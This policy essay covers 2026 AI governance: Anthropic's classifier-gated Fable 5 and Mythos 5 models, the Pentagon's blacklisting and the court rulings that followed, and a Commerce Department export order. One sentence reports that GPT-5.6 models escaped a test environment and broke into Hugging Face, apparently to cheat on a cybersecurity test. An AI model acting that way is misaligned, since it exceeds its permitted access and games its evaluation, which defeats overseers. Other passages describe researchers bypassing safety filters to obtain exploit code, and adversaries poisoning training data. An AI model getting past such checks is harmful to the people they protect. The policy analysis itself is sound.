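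A week later the company released similar abilities to the public, behind filters. Anthropic explained at the launch that Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, are the same underlying model. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and in the rest Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5. Glasswing partners get the model without the cyber filter. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filter but keep the cyber one.

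A country that wants to turn reactor fuel into bomb material has to enrich it further, but Fable 5 becomes Mythos 5 when the developer removes its filtering classifiers. A thief who copied the weights would get the model without them. In early tests, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the classifiers, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial.

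The arrangement outlasted a government order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to suspend both models, and has since become more elaborate. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a result such as a patch or an alert, so customers never instruct the model directly. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security professionals. OpenAI vets users similarly, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In effect, both companies screen customers and requests instead of dividing the model.

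The size of Mythos Preview's advance depends on whether one looks at exploiting flaws or finding them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit development, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

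The gain in finding flaws is less certain. In May 2026, 21 organizations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

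Seven months is a short lead for classifying models by capability. If the earlier trend had continued, a leading commercial model would have reached the same level by about November 2026. A fixed threshold that covered one unusual model in the spring would probably cover several companies' standard products by winter.

### Where the two uses become hard to tell apart

Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, asks how well one state could tell another's civilian AI from its military AI. The analysis covers a model's inputs, its capabilities, the system around it, and its deployment. Among the inputs, Hickey rates the ability to distinguish civilian from military use as low for data, very low for algorithms, and low to medium for compute. Capabilities become harder to distinguish as models become more general, because the long-term planning that helps a military commander also helps a company. The rating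 is medium for the surrounding software and high only for hardware. For deployment, the ability to distinguish the two depends on whether armed forces and businesses use specialized models or similar ones.

Hickey also expresses the carryover from civilian to military progress as a ratio. If an improvement of *x* percent in civilian ability brings an improvement of *y* percent in military ability, a *y/x* near 1 means that the two are hard to separate. In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio low, because models were too unreliable for many military settings and armed forces had barely adopted them. Adoption has since grown quickly, although the uses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil are mostly paperwork. For hacking, the ratio already looks high, since Mythos Preview's improvement at attacking systems came from its improvement at programming.

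Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology and that comparing it with nuclear technology puts too much emphasis on weapons. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb dominates nuclear politics. AI's most common uses will probably be commercial, or military but unrelated to weapons. Its strategic value also grows gradually with performance, as an engine's does, whereas even a crude atomic bomb changes a country's position at once. Kahn and Horowitz would rather build on the institutions that already govern particular uses, from product safety to weapons testing.

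This argument explains why it is so hard to find a military part of AI to hand to a defense agency. It is a weaker case for relying on sector-specific rules, because Mythos Preview's dangerous skill appeared in the general model, before anyone had built an application for a sector's regulator to examine.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, likewise find no special mode that separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. A system that helps chemists develop a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. But they overstate how sharply civilian and military nuclear work were divided when they write that enriching uranium to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose. Some research reactors have run on uranium enriched to that level.

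### The case for separate military models

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) conclude that this mixing may make it necessary to insulate military systems and people's personal data from commercial models.

Much of Khlaaf and colleagues' case concerns the security of the armed forces. Developers train commercial models on web pages that almost anyone can write, so an adversary can plant text designed to corrupt a model's behavior. An adversary can also practice an attack on a public model, then use it on a related military model. Developers also cannot fully document the sources of their data and human feedback, although makers of military and safety-critical systems normally have to. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases."

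Commercial training data contains personal information, and no reliable method keeps a model from exposing it. Khlaaf and colleagues also warn that an adversary could use a model trained on this data to identify and track people for targeting.

These are good reasons to want a separate military model, and money is probably not the main obstacle to building one. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly four months on 25,000 chips. At two or three dollars per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million to $210 million. A run ten times larger would cost up to $2.1 billion. Staff, data and failed experiments would add a lot, and the Pentagon would have to pay again for each generation of model, but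 it could still afford to.

Separating the data is harder than separating the weights, and a weapons model would need both. If the Pentagon pretrained its own model on the same web pages as a civilian one, the model would learn from the same planted text and personal information. Armed forces have plenty of manuals, reports and sensor recordings, but a model gets its general ability from training on a very wide range of text. The Pentagon would probably struggle to find trillions of words with a documented origin.

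A separate model would also have to keep up with companies that spread their costs over millions of civilian customers. GenAI.mil's users got Google's newest model within weeks of its preview. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that military-only models would still make mistakes and that attackers could extract data from their answers. They recommend first finding out whether anyone can build such models without commercial sources, and whether they would be more accurate.

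A successful military program could keep commercial weaknesses out of military systems, but commercial models would still have military abilities. If the Pentagon had trained its own model in 2025, Mythos Preview would have been just as good at breaking into software, and a civilian agency responsible for commercial AI would still have had to deal with that ability.

### Submarine reactors and power stations

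One objection is that nuclear engineers also shared technology between military and civilian projects. The Shippingport power station grew out of the Navy's work on submarine reactors. The government still licensed power stations separately from submarines, so a common origin need not prevent a division.

But Shippingport took only a design from the submarines, so someone still had to build a second reactor on land, with its own fuel and operators. The commercial stations that followed ran on uranium that was far less enriched than the Navy's. An inspector could examine the power station without going near the submarine, and nobody could turn one into the other by changing who was allowed to use it.

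The equivalent in AI would be a shared method, such as the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Two programs could both use transformers and still train separate models. But the Pentagon and Google's commercial customers use the same finished product, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The Pentagon can still keep its copy of a model apart from others, on a classified network with its own users and records, and a defense body can be responsible for what happens there. But much of what a safety tester needs to know is the same for every copy, such as whether the model can hack into a bank or learned something harmful from planted text. Fine-tuning can change what testers find, so the military version needs its own tests, but these would repeat much of the work done on the commercial version.

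The enrichment plants, which served the Navy and civilian utilities as a single system, are a closer nuclear parallel than Shippingport.

### Weapons that contain AI

Weapons that contain AI are much easier to separate from civilian technology than the general models behind them are. Dumbacher (2025) points out in *The Path of Most Resistance* that AI has no military effect until someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure. A drone that recognizes tanks has an airframe, a serial number and a budget line. Its software also often differs from a chatbot's. Hickey explains that a drone needs to navigate and react quickly using a computer small enough for it to carry, while a chatbot needs broad analytical ability and can run in a distant data center.

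For these reasons Hickey considers limits on weapons more workable than limits on models. The precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. Inspectors could count the missiles, check their serial numbers and watch their destruction. Confirming which AI model a weapon was running would be much harder, because its owner can easily change the software. This difficulty matters less when one government divides work among its own agencies. The Pentagon buys and tests its own weapons, and its directive on autonomous weapons already requires rigorous testing before deployment. A defense body could therefore take responsibility for a drone, its targeting software and the data used to train it.

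Military planning is harder to classify as civilian or weapons work. OpenAI argues that keeping its models off field devices rules out fully autonomous weapons. But an officer could still ask a general model in a data center to compare possible targets, then give the answer to a pilot, so the model would be involved in the strike without being installed in a weapon.

The distinction between weapons and civilian models is hardest to apply to cyberattacks. An exploit is text, and a general model can write it, test it and send it over the ordinary internet. The attacker needs no special hardware that a defense agency could register, and the attack damages only the victim's machine.

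## Can government development be separated from private development?

A government could also divide AI work by who develops it. A defense agency would be responsible for what the state builds for itself, and a civilian agency for what companies build to sell. Nuclear work in the United States came fairly close to this pattern, because the government owned the weapons plants and, until 1964, the fuel in civilian reactors.

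### What state ownership did for the nuclear division

When Congress let companies own power reactors in 1954, it kept the government's monopoly on plutonium and enriched uranium. Utilities had to lease the uranium in their reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission. The government also owned the plutonium that formed in the fuel, and paid the utilities for making it.

The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964 ended the government's monopoly on nuclear fuel by allowing companies to own it. From 1969, companies could also bring uranium to the AEC's plants and pay the agency to enrich it. The last fuel leases had to end by 1973. The government kept the enrichment plants, the plutonium reactors and the bomb factories.

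Congress could rearrange the AEC by statute because no private owner had to agree or be compensated. The 1974 Act moved the weapons program to ERDA in a few lines, and the plants, contracts and budgets went with it. Congress could later have moved the program to the Defense Department in the same way.

The NRC could license and inspect private reactors even though the government didn't own them. Private ownership is therefore a much bigger obstacle to separating civilian from weapons work than to separating regulators from developers.

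### Who pays for frontier AI

Private companies finance frontier AI and own the model weights, and the Pentagon is one of their customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of a discussion among more than 60 specialists, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centers at over $400 billion. Companies are making most of that investment, whereas the government paid for the Manhattan Project.

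The Pentagon is a small customer for Anthropic. In July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, which would be $25 million a quarter if spent in full and evenly. Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the agreement would have supplied about 0.15 percent of it. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

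The comparison understates defense-related revenue because military contractors also buy Claude for their own work. Anthropic told a court that losing this wider business could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. So the Pentagon has more influence through the companies that want its contracts than through its own spending on AI.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the falling-out between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and the facts are largely undisputed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than commercial customers. They could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

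Those limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked the model and had no technical way to enforce its terms. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at first, and granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

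Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract allow any lawful use. On February 24 he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interest of national defense, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

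Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. These orders affected the successors to both the civilian and weapons sides of the old AEC. The NRC turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons program inside the Department of Energy, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

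Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3. It was based on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Anthropic a hostile party. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on the draft contract.

### How two courts reached different answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures later that month, but the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to do so in April. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict."

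The Pentagon's main argument changed during the case. Michael first wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. He also said that Anthropic had stated at a meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to either limit.

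Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. The government's lawyers then argued that the real risk was the next version, which Anthropic could train to behave differently without telling anyone.

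Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it, had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand, and had applied a law about sabotage by adversaries too broadly. She set aside the designation and blocked the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

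| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
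| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Harmless, if an error at all |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The courts' rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive from much the same events.

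The appeals court defined a risk so broadly that a company can meet the definition by openly enforcing the terms of its license. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, warns that the ruling gives the government a way to coerce its suppliers. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also limits autonomous weapons and surveillance, so the government could probably use the same reasoning against OpenAI if the Pentagon came to dislike those limits.

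The Pentagon has a case regardless of Anthropic's motives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. An elected government, unlike a software company, answers for its wars. This is a strong reason to choose a different supplier, but a much weaker one to forbid a contractor from using Claude in its payroll department, as Hegseth's announcement did.

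On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon almost unchecked power over contractors without any evidence of bad intent (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the wider bans remain blocked.

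### What the Pentagon could not control

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no back door or remote switch. Judge Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The Pentagon can hold a working copy of a model on its own network, but it depends on the company for new versions.

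Judge Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on its classified networks. These agreements solved its problem with Anthropic's terms but did not give it control over how any supplier trains its models.

Having several suppliers helps the Pentagon, because it can replace one that refuses its terms if the others have something about as good. But an agency has less room to bargain when it finds one company's model clearly better than the rest. In April 2026, while the government was defending the designation in court, it was also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency was already deploying the model, according to press reports.

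The AEC also relied on private contractors, which may seem to weaken the contrast with AI. Contractor employees at ERDA's plants and laboratories outnumbered its own employees by more than ten to one, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. The contractors had influence because their employees knew how the plants and laboratories worked.

The government owned the nuclear weapons program's sites, equipment and plutonium, and it normally owned the inventions that contractors made at its expense. It paid the whole cost and was the only lawful buyer of the bombs. When Du Pont left Savannah River in 1989, Westinghouse took over the plant and most of its workforce, and the plant stayed in the weapons program. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it had to plan Claude's removal from its systems within 180 days. It could not hire another company,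 such as Google, to take over Anthropic's data centers and finish training the next Claude.

### Ways to gain more control

A government that wants a weapons program it can assign to one agency would have to own more of the technology than it does now, or settle for influence over the companies that own it.

| Arrangement | Who owns the weights? | A separable weapons program? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
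| Government-run project | Government | Yes | Probably tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Government-owned, company-run project | Government | Yes | Nearly as much, and reliance on the company's staff |
| Government shares in a company | Company | No | The price of the shares, and a conflict of interest |
| Permanent license to a copy | Company | Only until the copy is out of date | Repeated purchases |
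| Contract terms and reports | Company | No | Little money, but training stays with the company |

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Despite the name, the commission's detailed advice was to give long-term government contracts to leading AI, cloud and data center companies, which would mostly leave those companies owning what they built.

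A true counterpart to the AEC would have its own data centers, staff and weights, and Congress could move it between departments as it moved the bomb program. A very large training run would cost perhaps $2 billion, a small part of the budget. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on quarterly revenue of $17 billion, so it must be spending about $70 billion a year, much of it on serving customers. Even so, a government project that tried to keep up would probably need tens of billions a year, and it would have no customer revenue to offset the cost.

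Developing frontier AI in a separate government program would be expensive but not impossible, given that the United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion on its nuclear forces over the next decade. Hiring researchers may be harder than funding the program, since it would compete with companies that can offer them shares. Commercial models would also still have military abilities, even if the government built its own.

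The government could form a public–private partnership, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it owned plants and hired companies to run them. The Pentagon could build a data center, pay a company to train a model there, and keep the weights. This program would be separable from commercial development, and the government could replace the operator. But a leading company would have little reason to put its best methods into a model it would not own, unless the fee was very large. If it did use them, its engineers would apply what they learned to its commercial product.

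Existing partnerships are looser. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, connects the Department of Energy's laboratories and supercomputers with private AI companies to speed up research, but the companies keep their own models.

The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 without asking for a board seat. A similar stake in an AI company would bring income but not control. At Anthropic it would have little effect on decisions because, as Mowshowitz explains, the founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company. Buying a whole company would give the government control, but the company would still make one product for everyone. The government would be developer, seller and military customer at once, which would recreate much of the conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove in 1974.

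The Pentagon might have obtained Claude on its own terms if it had used the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, as Hegseth threatened, though Anthropic would surely have challenged that in court. Even then, the Pentagon would have had a company's product rather than its own program. The government can also restrict a company it doesn't own, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June.

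The Pentagon could buy a **permanent license** to keep a copy of a model, fine-tune it, and use it for any lawful purpose. An installed copy doesn't change by itself, so the supplier could not withdraw it or make it worse. The license would cost much less than training a new model, but the copy would quickly fall behind newer ones. Even Mythos Preview's lead in hacking was only about seven months.

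The government can ask AI companies it buys from for more information without owning them. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the *Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act*, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed in October 2026. The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and give the Pentagon 180 days to write the rules.

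Companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they secure their models, who has access to the weights and the training process, and whether a model has evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still complete and accurate. They would have to report national-security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious flaws or worrying behavior in a model within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

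These reports would give the Pentagon earlier warning of the changes it said it feared from Anthropic, but would not let it decide how a company trains the next model. A flaw reported to the Pentagon could also matter to hospitals and banks, so the civilian regulator proposed in other bills would need to hear about it too.

The duty to report would also apply only to companies with a large enough contract. A company could avoid it by turning down military work, and the Pentagon could end it by dropping the company. Anthropic would probably fall outside the law as long as the Pentagon excludes it, even though its models are among the most capable at breaking into computers.

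## A test case: the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The government can restrict an AI company's models even if the company sells it nothing. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to foreigners without a license. Anthropic responded by shutting both down for everyone, including Americans. The department was worried about hacking, but Fable 5 was also an ordinary commercial product, and most of its customers had nothing to do with hacking.

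### From a gap in the filters to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. Within three days, Amazon researchers found a way past the filters that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

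Accounts of what followed conflict. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which turned up minor flaws that other public models could also find.

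Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a license to provide either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

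The order did not bar American citizens from using the models. Anthropic cut off their access because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the two new models, lost access to them along with everyone else.

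Lutnick first restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On June 26 he allowed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, to use it, as Albergotti and Smith report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

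He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5, which had never been on general sale, returned more gradually. Anthropic restored it to a set of American organizations. Although the license requirement had ended, the company continued to discuss with the government when its other partners, at home and abroad, could regain access.

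Anthropic made concessions to get this result. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

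It is doubtful that the bypass justified the order. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed Fable 5 from the market but left the same ability on sale elsewhere, in one case from a company in China. The government's best argument is that a small gap in the filters might have led to a larger one that gave users access to the full hacking ability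 of Mythos 5.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on export control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require licenses for goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS, the department's export control bureau, normally does this through published rules. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on that company immediately and without public comment. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

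Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users from a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

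Commerce needed the "deemed export" rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats the design as exported to India. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

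The rule fits chip designs well because the colleague sees the design and can take the knowledge home. A Fable 5 user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is a "release" of the model. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The problem is similar for users abroad, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

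Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's authority plausible but thinks it depends on what Commerce meant to control. The weights are the clearest case, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would apply only to the foreign employees who handle them, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw. Commerce could instead control dangerous answers, because the rules count information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, as technology. That would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

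Commerce could also argue that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review responds that a skilled programmer can work backward from an ordinary finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. Distillation probably transfers more of what makes a model valuable than the analogy to software suggests, but it takes a huge number of queries, which a company can watch for without cutting off everyone else.

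In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover remote use, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. The chip rule of November 2026 largely avoids the question, because the exporter needs the license to ship the chips, and the customer's later use of them is not the export.

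The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believe foreigners could unlock a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This is a fair defense of acting quickly, but it leaves open whether answering a question is an export.

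A court might have settled the question. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that no statute gave Commerce the power to issue it. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. That argument was promising because the Supreme Court had ruled against the administration's emergency tariffs in February.

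Legion dropped the suit in July, after the models became available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore produced no ruling on deemed exports, and Commerce could send another company the same kind of letter.

### OpenAI's staged release

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that the administration cleared a broad release by July 8. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default.

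| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | On general sale | Vetted partners | Not released |
| June 12 | Shut down | Shut down | Not released |
| June 26 | Still shut down | More than 100 US institutions | Selected partners |
| July 1 | Back worldwide | Vetted organizations | Selected partners |
| July 8 | On general sale | Vetted organizations | Cleared for broad release |

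GPT-5.6's limited release lasted 12 days and Fable 5's shutdown lasted 18, but the limited release did much less harm because nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6, whereas Legion's programmers lost a tool they were already using. A government that wants to check a model therefore has good reason to do so before release. OpenAI cooperated under pressure, though, since it had just seen the government take its competitor's best models off the market.

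Restricting a model to approved customers also does not prevent accidents at the developer. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that one of the GPT-5.6 models and an unreleased prototype had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

### Why the order hit so many people

It seems the government could not have stopped dangerous use of Fable 5 without also stopping civilian use. A foreign intelligence officer with an account would have used the same model, on the same servers, as an accountant. Even a perfect nationality check would have cut off foreign hospitals along with foreign spies, but left American criminals with access.

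But Lutnick's letter of June 26 is evidence against this conclusion. Commerce used the same legal power to restore access to the more dangerous version of the model for a list of named institutions, including their foreign staff. It could have written such a list two weeks earlier. Fable 5 returned to the general public after Anthropic changed a filter. The government and the company could separate users and requests to some extent, even if they could not separate a civilian model from a military one.

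Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, blames the lack of a standard process for checking security claims and the lack of remedies between doing nothing and a shutdown. In June a private report from Amazon, a competitor, led to the order, and no independent check of the report has been made public. Amazon also invests in Anthropic, so its motives were probably mixed. Rasser would match the remedy to the finding. A narrow bypass might call for a patch and monitoring, and a moderate risk for narrower access and better logging. The government would reserve temporary restrictions and emergency orders for serious threats, and a new agency would make these decisions.

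This explanation fits the facts better, since a patch and some promises ended the dispute. It also partly explains the suspicion that the government was acting on a grudge. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. A written finding would have made it easier to tell whether the order was based on security concerns.

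To use Rasser's scale, someone would still have to judge quickly how serious a bypass is. In June, Sacks saw a cyber weapon in a finding that Anthropic considered routine repair work. Anthropic has proposed scoring bypasses on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. By Anthropic's own tests, the June bypass would score low on added ability. Anthropic is drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. These companies would be grading flaws in their own products, so a government would be unwise to rely on their scores alone.

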